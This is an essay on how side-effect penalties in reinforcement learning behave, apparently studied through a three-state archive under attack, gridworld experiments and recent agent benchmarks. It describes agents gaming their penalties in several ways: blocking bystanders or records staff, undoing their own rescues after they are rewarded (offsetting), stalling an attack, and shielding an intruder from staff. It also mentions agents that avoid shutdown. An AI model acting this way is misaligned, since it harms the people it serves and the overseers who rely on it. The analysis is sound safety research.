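# The choice of baseline in side-effect penalties when an adversary is changing the world

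## Side-effect penalties and a small example with an attacker

A side-effect penalty reduces an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually settles on the behaviour that earns the most. The reward describes the task, and the penalty covers what the designer left out of that description, chiefly that everything unrelated to the task should stay as it was. Researchers also call the penalty an impact measure or an impact regularizer.

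Measuring a change requires a reference state, called the baseline. Designers can use the world as it was when the agent started, as it would be if the agent had never acted, or as it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action. The choice makes little difference when only the agent changes the world, but it matters a good deal when other things are changing too.

The literature mostly deals with harmless changes, such as the moving hands of a clock or a person eating lunch. Here, an attacker is another actor who deliberately makes changes that the agent's operators do not want, and the agent, called the defender, has the job of protecting something. If the defender stops the attack, the world differs from how it would have gone without its intervention. If it does nothing, the world no longer looks as it did before the attack. Each of these counts as a change under some baseline,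 so a penalty meant to save vases may fall on the rescue, the loss, both or neither.

### The vase in the robot's path

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward only concerns the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because that is quicker than going around it. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the designer would need a separate penalty for each. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to all the others, and an agent may disrupt them badly for a tiny gain on the task.

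With a general penalty for change, the designer would not need that list. Amodei and colleagues gave two reasons it might work. Knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot's job is painting or cleaning, so a penalty made for one task could carry over to another. And side effects are likely to be bad on average, since they disturb a status quo that may already reflect what people want. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into a part about the task, which designers can anticipate fairly well, and a part about the environment, which would have to cover everything else that could go wrong. A penalty on large changes roughly approximates the environment part, and it assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

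That assumption is less safe when there is an attacker, because the operators may be very happy with the current state of the world but not with where it is heading. "Leave things as they are" and "let things take their course" are then different instructions, and the general idea of penalizing change does not determine which one the agent will follow.

### Reward minus weighted deviation

A flat ban on irreversible change rules out too much, although it would be simpler than a penalty. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent whose task is to make an omelette. Broken eggs can't be restored, so a rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette no matter how much the designer wanted it. A penalty should be larger than the small gain from walking through the vase but smaller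 than the large reward for the omelette, so that the agent is still penalized for breaking eggs but makes the omelette anyway. This matters for a defender, whose whole task is to change what would otherwise happen.

In symbols, the agent maximizes the sum over time of

total reward at step t = r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ ; bₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, r is the task reward and bₜ is the baseline. The deviation measure d turns the gap between the actual state and the baseline into a number, and the penalty weight β (sometimes written λ or μ) sets how much that number counts against the task. Lindner and colleagues note that most proposals have this form, and that researchers can study the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight separately.

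Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) made the earliest proposal in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, which went online in 2017. They gave the AI a utility function U = u − μR, where u represents the active goal and R the impact. They wanted u to be bounded and R unbounded, so that the AI could not offset a large impact with an even larger success. To measure impact, they suggested tracking millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Krakovna and colleagues replaced such lists with relative reachability in 2018, and Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed attainable utility preservation in *Conservative Agency* a year later. The discussion below concerns these last two measures.

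Both are defined in a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k. One of the actions is the no-op, which means the agent does nothing for one time step.

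An MDP has only one agent. Whatever a bystander, a machine, the weather or an attacker does is part of the transition rule. The mathematics therefore treats an attack in progress just like a vase on a conveyor belt, and the formula above contains no term for anyone's intentions.

### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is s₀, the state of the world when the agent began to operate. It is the easiest baseline to obtain because it requires no simulation. Amodei and colleagues considered a penalty on distance from the initial state and called it "very naive" because the agent would resist every other source of change, including other agents' actions. Later authors call this behaviour interference.

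The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in had the agent done nothing since the start, which is the state reached by applying the no-op t times from s₀. Armstrong and Levinstein used a stricter version, in which the AI never came on at all. To give that world a non-zero probability, they imagined the start signal running along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Lindner and colleagues note that the two versions differ slightly, since an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. For example, a guard who does nothing may still deter intruders. The inaction baseline has a known weakness called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own effect, even a wanted one, to return the world to the baseline.

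Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which at each step compares the current state with the one that would have resulted from applying the no-op once in the previous state, sₜ₋₁. An agent that does nothing therefore never incurs a penalty. Since one step is often too short for consequences to show, careful versions add an inaction rollout, a forecast of what follows from a given state if the agent does nothing.

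An example from Krakovna and colleagues shows how the starting-state baseline differs from the other two. A conveyor belt is carrying sushi to a person who will eat it, and the agent has an unrelated task across the room. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the world differs from s₀ even if the agent never went near the belt. The sushi would also have been eaten if the agent had done nothing, either from the start or from the last step onward, so its being eaten is not a difference from the other two baselines.

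Turner and colleagues read each baseline as an assumption about where good order in the world comes from. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world was in order when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline assumes that the processes already running at that moment will put it in order. The stepwise inaction baseline assumes that processes keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does. The last two assumptions look doubtful when an attacker is present, because one of the processes is the attack.

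All of this assumes that "doing nothing" is well defined. In an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that doing nothing is usually a no-op in toy environments but is not so well defined in the real world. Some authors therefore compute the baseline using a default policy, a fixed way of behaving that stands in for doing nothing.

### Two deviation measures

A baseline is only a state, and there are many ways of saying how far another state is from it. Relative reachability (RR) ignores how things look and asks what the agent could still bring about. Write R(x ; s) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. In the undiscounted version, R is the highest probability of ever arriving, over all the ways the agent could behave. Where nothing depends on chance, this is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it cannot. The discounted version uses γ to the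 power of the number of steps, so that distant states count for less than near ones. RR is then the average loss of reachability over all N states:

d(sₜ ; bₜ) = (1/N) · Σₛ max( R(bₜ ; s) − R(sₜ ; s), 0 )

Krakovna and colleagues work this out for a room with two vases and an agent that can break either. The room has four states: both vases whole, only vase 1 broken, only vase 2 broken, and both broken. If the agent has broken vase 1 and the baseline is the room with both vases whole, the agent can no longer reach "both whole" or "only vase 2 broken". These are two of the four states, so the undiscounted penalty is 1/2. If the baseline is instead the room with only vase 2 broken, "both whole" is unreachable from the baseline too. The agent has then lost one state, "only vase 2 broken", and the penalty is 1/4.

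The last comparison also contains a gain, because the agent can reach "only vase 1 broken" from the actual room, which is already in that state, but not from the baseline. The max in the formula discards this gain. Counting only losses in this way is called the truncated difference. The absolute difference replaces the max with |R(bₜ ; s) − R(sₜ ; s)|, which counts both losses and gains. This raises the penalty in the last case from 1/4 to 1/2 and leaves the earlier case at 1/2, since that case contains no gain.

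Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward that the agent could expect to collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up how far an action moves these values away from what the no-op would leave:

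penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |

Turner and colleagues divide this sum by a scale, Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op), so that the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and subtract λ times the result from the task reward. If a single auxiliary goal is worth 10 after the no-op and 7 after some action, the penalty is 3 and the scaled penalty is 0.3, so with λ = 0.67 the action lowers the agent's reward by about 0.2. An action that raised the value to 13 would be penalized equally. They chose the absolute difference because an agent that avoids being shut down gains ability compared with doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize that gain.

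In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) write RR and AUP in the same notation. Each penalty is a weighted sum over a set of values. To get each term, they subtract the value's level in the actual state from its level in the baseline, then apply either the truncated or the absolute difference. In RR, each value is the ability to reach a particular state, and in AUP, it is the ability to do well on an auxiliary goal. RR was introduced with the inaction baseline and the truncated difference, and AUP with the stepwise baseline and the absolute difference. However, either measure can be used with any baseline and either difference, and a defender's penalty depends on the whole combination.

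### The two gridworld studies

Most of the experimental evidence below comes from two studies in gridworlds, which are small boards of squares where an agent moves one square at a time and pushes or removes what it touches.

In a revised version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values, one for each pair of state and action. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. Its rate of random exploration fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 9,000 episodes and then stayed at 0. The results are averages over 20 random seeds. They tested each of the three baselines with several deviation measures, including RR and AUP's attainable utility, in discounted and undiscounted versions and with truncated and absolute differences. They left out undiscounted attainable utility, which had trouble converging. They used a perfect model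 of the environment to get the outcomes of the no-op.

Each environment has a performance function, hidden from the agents, that represents what the designer really wants. For each penalty in each environment, the authors tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and used the one that scored best on this function. This favors every penalty, so when one still fails, a poor choice of weight is unlikely to be the reason.

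Turner and colleagues used five environments and did not tune the weight for each one. By default, they set λ to 0.67 and the discount factor to 0.996, and drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random for each trial. One version of AUP learned without a model over 6,000 episodes. The other AUP agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, and included variants with the starting-state baseline, the inaction baseline and a penalty on decreases only. Turner and colleagues also tested RR with an inaction baseline and a weight of 0.2. Agents earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 2 points for causing the side effect, a deduction they never saw.

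The environments of the two studies overlap a good deal:

| Situation | Krakovna and colleagues | Turner and colleagues | What changes besides the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box or crate that can get stuck in a corner | Box | Options | Nothing |
| Something on its way to a person | Sushi | Interference | A belt carries sushi, or a pallet moves along |
| A vase to rescue from a belt | Vase | Offset | The belt carries the vase to its end |
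| An off-switch the agent could disable | Survival Incentive | Correction | A shutdown is coming |
| A person in the way | (none) | Damage | The person paces back and forth |

None of the environments in this table includes an attacker. The belts and pallets are neutral processes, the people are bystanders, and the operators want the shutdown. The vase on the belt comes closest to a defender's task, because the agent earns its reward by preventing a loss. These experiments bear on attackers only through the penalty formula, which is the same whether a neutral process or an attacker is changing the world.

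### Work in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on side effects concerns language-model agents that use tools to send mail, edit files and move appointments. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests eleven frontier models on 201 office tasks. The model made a change that the user had not authorized in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The benchmark compares every write the agent makes with a list of permitted writes and uses no baseline state, so an agent that writes nothing commits no violations, whatever it fails to prevent. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) extends the idea of a side effect to reading, with cases in which looking something up removes an option that the agent needs later.

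*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes by how far the agent could undo them, and cites relative reachability as a precedent. Its experiments with files ran into a practical problem related to the choice of baseline, because restoring a file to its contents before the agent's edit also erased whatever another writer had added since. The paper also replays recorded runs that included attacks, but those attacks plant instructions in what the agent reads. They differ from the case where a third party destroys something while the agent decides whether to step in.

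Some recent papers still use the older formulas. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) builds its penalty on the stepwise inaction baseline. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, reuse the form of the AUP penalty for language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, set the line between beneficial and detrimental performance at the value of a world in which nobody deploys the agent. This world is similar to Armstrong and Levinstein's reference world, but they use it to judge agents rather than as part of the agents' reward.

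### The archive

We can apply the formulas to an attack with only three states. An attacker is about to erase a digital archive, and the defender has one step to respond.

- **T** (threatened): the archive is intact and an attack is pending.
- **P** (protected): the archive is intact and the attack is over.
- **D** (destroyed): the archive is gone for good.

| From | If the defender does nothing | If the defender acts |
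|---|---|---|
| T | D | Blocking leads to P |
| P | P | Deleting the archive leads to D |
| D | D | No action helps |

The example includes a delete action because a defender with enough access to protect an archive will often have enough to erase it. Without that action, the example would not show when a penalty makes erasing attractive.

Nothing here depends on chance, so undiscounted reachability is a matter of yes or no. Each row of the next table gives the state the defender is in, and each column a state it might want to reach:

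| From | To T | To P | To D |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entry from T to T follows the convention that a state is reachable from itself in zero steps, even though the defender cannot stay in T, because doing nothing there leads to D and blocking leads to P. Krakovna and colleagues use the same convention in their two-vase calculation. The entry from P to T is 0 because a blocked attack does not come back and the defender cannot restore the threat. Operators would probably not call this a loss, but RR weights the three states equally, so "archive under threat" has the same weight of 1/3 as "archive safe".

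The table also works for a simple form of AUP. Turner and colleagues regard RR as a special case of their measure, with one auxiliary goal per state, so the columns can represent the goals of being in T, P and D.

The example is deliberately simple. There is only one attack, the attacker follows a fixed script without reacting to the defender, and the defender knows all of this. The penalties are calculated from the published formulas, without training an agent. Such calculations can go wrong. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, admitted to Krakovna that he had misjudged what relative reachability does in his own example because he had missed something in the definition. The example here has only three states and nine entries, so a reader can check every step.

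Suppose the defender starts in T. One step later, the archive is either protected or destroyed. The penalties for blocking and for standing by depend on which baseline the formula uses and which differences count.

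## Starting-state baselines charge the defender for an attack that succeeds

The defender in the archive example begins in T, so a starting-state baseline compares every later state with T. From T the defender could reach all three states, and undiscounted RR is the share of them that it has lost:

| State after one step | Can still reach T? | Can still reach P? | Can still reach D? | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
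| P, after blocking | No | Yes | Yes | 1/3 |
| D, after standing by | No | No | Yes | 2/3 |

Standing by incurs twice the penalty of blocking, so the penalty alone favours defence. The truncated and absolute differences agree here because every state can be reached from the starting state, so none can become easier to reach. The simple form of AUP ranks the two choices the same way. Before scaling, the penalty is 2 for standing by and 1 for blocking.

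Krakovna and colleagues published an equivalent calculation for a vase on a conveyor belt, which can be on the belt, safely off it, or broken. They used discounted reachability and summed the losses instead of averaging them. The penalty is β per step if the agent rescues the vase and β(1 + γ) if it lets the vase fall. Setting γ to 1 and dividing by three gives the figures for the archive.

The agent pays the penalty at every step, so the gap grows with time. With β = 0.6 and ten steps to go, standing by incurs a total penalty of 4 and blocking incurs 2. Even a defender with no task reward would block the attack if blocking took less than 2 units of effort. A larger penalty weight therefore gives the agent a stronger incentive to step in, although people usually expect it to make an agent more cautious.

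The penalty also gives the defender no reason to undo its work. If the defender deleted the archive after saving it, the penalty would rise from 1/3 to 2/3. This is consistent with experiments by Krakovna and colleagues and by Turner and colleagues, in which agents with a starting-state baseline took the vase off the belt and left it off. But those agents also earned a reward for the rescue, so the results don't show what the penalty would do alone.

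### The remaining third

Blocking still incurs a penalty of 1/3 because the defender can no longer reach T, the state with an attack pending. Standing by incurs the same penalty for losing T, so that penalty doesn't affect the choice between them. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. If T had a weight of zero and the other two states kept theirs, blocking would incur no penalty and standing by would incur 1/3. But someone would have to know beforehand that losing T doesn't matter, and designers turned to a general penalty partly to avoid having to list which states matter.

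The extra third does matter if the defender can also stall, holding the attacker off for one more step without ending the attack. The world then stays in T and the penalty is zero. If the task reward depends only on the archive being intact, stalling earns β/3 more per step than blocking. The defender then does best by keeping the attack pending for as long as it can, although the operators would presumably prefer that it end the attack.

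### The sushi and the pallet

Researchers rejected the starting-state baseline because of how it behaves without an attacker. In the first version of Krakovna and colleagues' conveyor-belt environment, the belt carries either a vase or sushi and moves one square after each of the agent's actions. The agent can push the object off the belt by stepping into its square. It earns 50 points for removing the vase and nothing for removing the sushi, and the two environments are otherwise the same.

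Agents with the starting-state baseline removed the sushi even though the task reward was always zero, so only the penalty could have motivated this interference. A later version of the experiment added a rewarded goal because training had trouble converging without one. With the starting-state baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility still removed the sushi.

A small penalty is enough to produce this. In a small worked model of the sushi case, each movement reduces the agent's reward by m. The totals that Krakovna and colleagues give for each course of action imply that the agent puts the food away whenever β(γ + 2γ²) is greater than m. When γ is close to 1, this holds for any β above about m/3.

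Turner and colleagues found the same behaviour with a pallet moving towards a person. The agent had to reach a goal square and could block the pallet by touching it. Of the seven kinds of agent they tested, only AUP with the starting-state baseline went out of its way to stop the pallet. A Q-learning agent with no penalty left it alone, so in this case the safety measure created the problem.

An agent may even break something to keep it where it was. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that has to reach a door in a room where a toy train runs around a track. One version of the robot is penalized for any difference between the room's current features and its starting features, including the train's position. It immediately steps on the train and breaks it, so that it stops moving. A relative reachability agent walks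 around the train, but it also uses an inaction baseline, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the baseline from that of the deviation measure.

These experiments show that the penalty can make an agent intervene without any reward for doing so. The calculation for the archive suggests that the same would happen with an attack. That would help with the defender's task, but the same incentive could also lead the agent to interfere with other people in the building.

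### Authorized deletion

Suppose a records officer is about to erase the archive because the legal retention period has ended. The states and transitions are the same as before, except that "an attack is pending" becomes "a lawful deletion is pending". The penalty is still 2/3 for standing by and 1/3 for blocking, so it gives the defender as much reason to stop the officer as to stop the attacker.

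A designer can try to use the task reward to separate the cases, rewarding the defender for stopping attacks and deducting points for obstructing staff. The deduction then has to exceed the penalty of β/3 per step that the defender avoids by obstructing them. It also has to cover every legitimate change that might occur, so the designer again needs the long list of exceptions. The designer could instead exempt particular actors from the penalty, but that has its own difficulties.

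*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a forum post by Krakovna under that username, treats interference as a failure of the baseline's basic purpose. In the comments, Vika explains that a baseline represents what happens by default and is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause. Specifying what should happen instead usually takes human input specific to the environment, which impact measures try to do without. By this standard, the starting-state baseline protects the archive by accident, because it makes the defender responsible for the actions of both the attacker and the officer.

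*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) formally defines interference. Its method rewards an agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks, which can lead the agent to block other agents' irreversible actions. To prevent this, the method leaves out tasks that would not be achievable under a default course of action, such as doing nothing. The paper shows that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments. In the archive example, doing nothing leads to D, so the method would leave out every task that needs the archive, and the agent would lose this reason to protect it.

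### After the archive is gone

If the attack succeeds and the loss is permanent, the defender is penalized 2/3 at every remaining step, whatever it does. The case where it can repair the damage is more useful. With relative reachability, a starting-state baseline can give the defender little or no incentive to make the repair, even though Naiff and Goel write that such a baseline gives the agent incentives to force the environment back to its initial state.

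Suppose there is a backup that the defender can always restore, taking it from D to P in k steps. Under undiscounted RR, P is now reachable from D, so being in D costs only 1/3, the same as being in P. The defender has lost nothing that it could not get back, and the penalty gives it no reason to start the restoration. Discounting makes a slow recovery more expensive. The truncated penalty in D becomes

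(1 + γ − γ^k) / 3

while the penalty in P is still 1/3. A completed repair therefore saves (γ − γ^k)/3 per step, which is zero if restoring takes one step. If it takes ten steps and γ is 0.99, the saving is about 0.03, less than a tenth of what the defender saves per step by preventing a permanent loss. An operator who wants the archive back promptly had better put that in the task reward. Whether other baselines do better on repair is a question for the stepwise case.

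Another deviation measure, unreachability, looks only at whether the agent can get back to the baseline:

d(sₜ ; bₜ) = 1 − R(sₜ ; bₜ)

In the archive example, the defender cannot return to T from either P or D. Blocking and standing by both incur a penalty of 1, the maximum, so the penalty no longer favours defence. Deleting the archive after a successful rescue would not increase the penalty.

Starting from a safer state only delays the problem. Two intact archives that are not under attack, with a defender that can delete either, have the same structure as the room with two vases. RR rises to 1/2 when an attacker erases one archive and to 3/4 when the attacker erases the other. Unreachability rises to 1 with the first loss and stays there, so the defender avoids no further penalty by saving the remaining archive.

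Krakovna and colleagues observed this saturation in two environments. In the box environment, the agent has to push a box out of its way and should avoid pushing it into a corner, where it gets stuck. Any push makes the starting state unreachable, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Pushing the box into the corner therefore adds nothing to the penalty, and the unreachability agents did so. In the sushi environment, the starting state was never reachable, so the penalty was always 1 and acted like a fixed penalty for moving. The agents left the sushi alone, but only because the penalty was the same for every outcome.

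Arbital's *Low impact*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a similar failure in a penalty that counts how many variables an agent affects. Every action affects practically everything to some tiny degree, so the count is at its maximum whatever the agent does. An attacker could deliberately saturate the unreachability penalty by destroying one cheap but irreplaceable object, which would make the starting state unreachable. The penalty would then not increase with the attacker's later successes or with any damage the defender did while fighting back. RR is harder to saturate this way because its sum still includes the other states.

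### A starting state that is already compromised

All of this assumes that the world was worth preserving when the operators switched the defender on, but an intruder may already have been tampering with it.

Suppose an intruder already has an account on the archive's server. The defender can close the account, but it can't bring the intruder back afterwards. The two possible states are "intruder present" and "intruder gone", and the baseline is "intruder present". Leaving the account open incurs no penalty. Closing it makes "intruder present" unreachable, which incurs a penalty of 1/2 at every step from then on. If the security staff are about to close the account themselves, the defender incurs the same penalty if it lets them and none if it stops them, so the penalty gives the defender a reason to protect the intruder from the staff.

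The designer could instead use a record of the server from before the break-in as the baseline. Closing the account would then incur no penalty. Leaving it open would incur no penalty under the truncated difference, but a penalty of 1/2 under the absolute difference, because the state with the intruder can reach something that the clean state cannot. This baseline works only if someone knows that a break-in happened and roughly when, and a defender's operators may well not know.

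A clean starting state can still be one that the operators want to change. Shah and colleagues tested this with a toy train that stops after ten steps unless someone gives it a new battery. The people want the train to keep running, but in the harder version the robot's task reward covers only reaching the door. A robot penalized for differences from the starting features failed this version because using a battery counted as a side effect. When the task reward included the train, the robot succeeded only if the penalty weight was small. Lindner and colleagues give a larger example, in which an agent working on something else discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. An impact penalty would discourage the agent from removing it.

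Shah and colleagues' own method treats the starting state as evidence of what a person wanted, rather than as something to preserve. In their example, one battery is missing and the train is running, so the robot infers that the person probably wanted the train to run and delivers the other battery. The method handled both versions of the task, but it depends on knowing whose actions shaped the starting state. If an intruder had spent the previous week rearranging the server, a defender using this method could attribute the intruder's preferences to the operators and might then actively pursue them.

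## Inaction baselines can charge the defender for preventing damage

The inaction baseline gives the defender no reason to obstruct the records officer. If the defender had done nothing from the start, the archive would have disappeared after one step and stayed gone, so the baseline is D from then on. Standing by also leads to D, so its penalty is zero. But the states and transitions are the same when an attacker erases the archive. Standing by again has no penalty, and blocking the attacker can incur one because the archive still exists, unlike in the baseline.

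The size of that penalty depends on which differences count and on whether distance matters. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2019), a revision of the paper that introduced RR, sets the reachability discount γ to 0.99. The table below uses the same value.

| Version of RR | Blocking, if the defender can delete the archive | Blocking, if it cannot | Standing by |
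|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted, absolute | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Discounted, absolute | about 0.337 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Undiscounted, truncated | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Discounted, truncated | about 0.0033 | 1/3 | 0 |

In P the defender has an intact archive, which it could never recover from D. The absolute difference includes this gain, but the truncated difference does not. The defender in P would also need one step to reach D, by deleting the archive, whereas the baseline world is already in D. This extra step doesn't affect undiscounted reachability. With discounting, the reachability of D falls from 1 to 0.99, and the truncated penalty is a third of that loss, or 0.0033. If deleting the archive took k steps, the penalty would be (1 − γ^k)/3, which is about 0.03 for ten steps and 0.21 for a hundred.

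Denying the defender the power to delete, as a precaution, raises the penalty for a rescue. In the undiscounted truncated version, the penalty goes from 0 to 1/3 because the defender can no longer bring about the result of the attack. The same happens whenever an attacker can do something that the defender can't, such as encrypting the archive with a key that only the attacker holds.

### Causing an event and preventing it

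In the first version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues argued against symmetric deviation measures, which give the same number when the actual state and the baseline are swapped. An event the agent causes happens in the actual world but not in the baseline, while an event it prevents happens in the baseline but not in the actual world. A symmetric measure therefore assigns the same penalty for causing an event as for preventing it.

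The absolute difference penalizes destroying the archive and saving it equally. A vandal that starts in P, with no attack pending, and deletes the archive has P as its baseline and D as its actual state, so its undiscounted penalty is 1/3. A defender that saves the archive from an attacker has D as its baseline and P as its actual state, and also incurs 1/3. With the truncated difference, the vandal still incurs 1/3 but the defender incurs nothing.

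That is a good argument for truncation, although Turner and colleagues counted gains to address agents that avoid being shut down. In the revised paper, Krakovna and colleagues accept that counting gains can hinder an agent from making desirable changes more than penalizing only losses would.

For a defender, the price rises with the damage it averts. Suppose an attack would erase m archives at once and the defender can delete any of them. If it saves them all, it can still reach every combination of surviving and deleted archives, 2^m in total. In the baseline world it can reach only the one with nothing left. Leaving out the states with an attack pending, to which neither world can return, the undiscounted absolute difference is

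1 − 1/2^m

This is 1/2 for one archive, 3/4 for two and 7/8 for three. A defender might earn a reward of 0.6β for each step with every archive intact. It would stop an attack on one archive, because the penalty would be 0.5β per step, but it would allow an attack on two, because the penalty for stopping it would be 0.75β per step.

If the defender earns its reward simply for ending the attack, it can also lower its penalty from 3/4 to 1/4 per step by waiting until the attacker has erased one of the two archives and then saving only the other.

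AUP can make the increase steeper. Suppose there are ten archives and ten auxiliary goals, one per archive, each worth 1 if the defender can keep that archive and 0 otherwise. Saving m archives changes m of these values, so the unscaled penalty is m. Turner and colleagues divide this by the total value left after a no-op, which is 10 − m at the moment of blocking. The scaled penalty is about 0.11 for saving one archive, 1 for saving five and 9 for saving nine. If the attack would destroy all ten, the divisor is zero and the scaled penalty is undefined.

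The underlying problem is that these penalties measure the size of a change but not whether it is good. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Lowering the penalty weight doesn't help, because the system still has no reason to prefer the harmless waste.

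### Rescuing the vase and putting it back

A penalty for a successful defence can discourage the agent from defending, and can also lead it to undo the defence afterwards, which is the offsetting problem. Turner and colleagues imagine a robot that earns a reward for rescuing items thrown out by mistake. With an inaction baseline, it might rescue a vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away, since the penalty continues for as long as the vase stays whole.

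Both gridworld studies tested this with a vase on a conveyor belt. In the version that Krakovna and colleagues used, the episode lasts 20 steps and moving costs nothing, so once the agent has earned its reward for the rescue it has plenty of time and nothing else to do. Like agents with a starting-state baseline, those with a stepwise inaction baseline left the vase safe. With the inaction baseline, the outcome depended on the deviation measure:

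| Deviation measure with the inaction baseline | Result |
|---|---|
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Left the vase safe |
| Unreachability, discounted | Put it back on the belt |
| RR, undiscounted, truncated | Left the vase safe |
| RR, undiscounted, absolute | Put it back on the belt |
| RR, discounted, truncated | Put it back on the belt |
| RR, discounted, absolute | Put it back on the belt |
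| Attainable utility, discounted, truncated | Mixed |
| Attainable utility, discounted, absolute | Put it back on the belt |

Krakovna and colleagues say the mixed result is probably due to convergence problems. The relative reachability (RR) results match the calculation for the archive. The agents put the vase back under exactly those versions of RR that give blocking a penalty above zero. Undiscounted truncated RR gives the rescue no penalty, so the agent has nothing to offset. The agent can always return the vase to the belt and let it break, so the rescue removes no options, and the truncated difference ignores the options it adds.

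Even a very small penalty made agents break the vase. Discounted truncated RR failed even at the best of the eight weights. When moving doesn't reduce the reward, any positive penalty makes the broken vase slightly more attractive than the intact one, however small the weight.

In the version by Turner and colleagues, the RR agent, which used truncated differences and a discount of 0.996, and AUP with the inaction baseline both put the vase back. Ordinary AUP and the agent with no side-effect penalty left it alone. The two AUP agents differed only in their baseline, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence that the inaction baseline is responsible for the vase being put back.

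In both studies, the conveyor belt would have broken the vase by a fixed process, and the agents knew it would. The results therefore apply to an attack only if it is about as predictable as the belt.

### Deleting the archive after the reward

In the archive example, suppose the defender earns a single reward of 1 for blocking the attack, and ten steps remain. If the penalty is undiscounted RR with the absolute difference and a weight of 0.6, the defender loses 0.2 on each step that the archive is intact.

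| Plan | Task reward | Total penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand by | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block and keep the archive | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Block, then delete the archive | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The defender scores highest by stopping the attacker and then deleting the archive itself. A larger one-off reward doesn't prevent this, because the defender gets the reward whether or not it later deletes the archive. If the defender had no delete rights, saving the archive would incur a total penalty of 4, so with a reward of 1 the defender would let the attack succeed.

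With discounted truncated RR the incentive is much weaker. Keeping the archive costs 0.002 per step, so deleting it after one step saves only 0.018 over the remaining nine. The general condition is that the defender keeps the archive if deleting it would cost more than

k · β(1 − γ)/3

where k is the number of steps left after the deletion. The first version of the RR paper gives the same condition for a vase, except that it sums over states instead of averaging. A small effort would be enough to protect the archive in a ten-step example. But a defender that runs for 10,000 steps, with no discounting of its own rewards, saves about 20 by deleting the archive early on.

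Undiscounted truncated RR removes the incentive to delete but doesn't create an incentive to keep. After the reward, P and D both have a penalty of zero, so even a small saving on storage would make deletion worthwhile. The vase experiments had no such saving.

A second attack makes offsetting even easier, because the defender can let the attacker delete the archive instead of doing it itself. The archive is missing from the baseline world, so losing it now brings the actual world closer to the baseline. With the absolute difference, letting the second attacker through lowers the defender's penalty by β/3 per step. Unless it would earn another reward for stopping the second attack, the defender therefore has a reason to stop the first attack and let the second succeed.

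The incentive does not lapse with time either. Naiff and Goel point out that if an agent made a large change before it had any penalty for doing so, the inaction baseline would favour reversing the change regardless of the harm. Suppose an operator adds such a penalty to a defender that has already protected the archive for a year, and the baseline runs from the day the defender started. Every attack the defender stopped now counts as something to undo. Naiff and Goel note that late reversals are also worse because people may have made decisions based on the change. For instance, the archive's staff may have thrown out their paper copies by then.

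The repeated penalty remains a reason to avoid this baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise version partly so that the agent is not penalized several times for the effects of one action.

### Offsetting that operators want

A rule against all offsetting would be too strict, since a defender often has to make temporary changes. It might suspend every staff account during an attack, and the operators would want it to restore them afterwards. Staff can log in in the baseline world, so the inaction baseline gives the defender a reason to restore the accounts.

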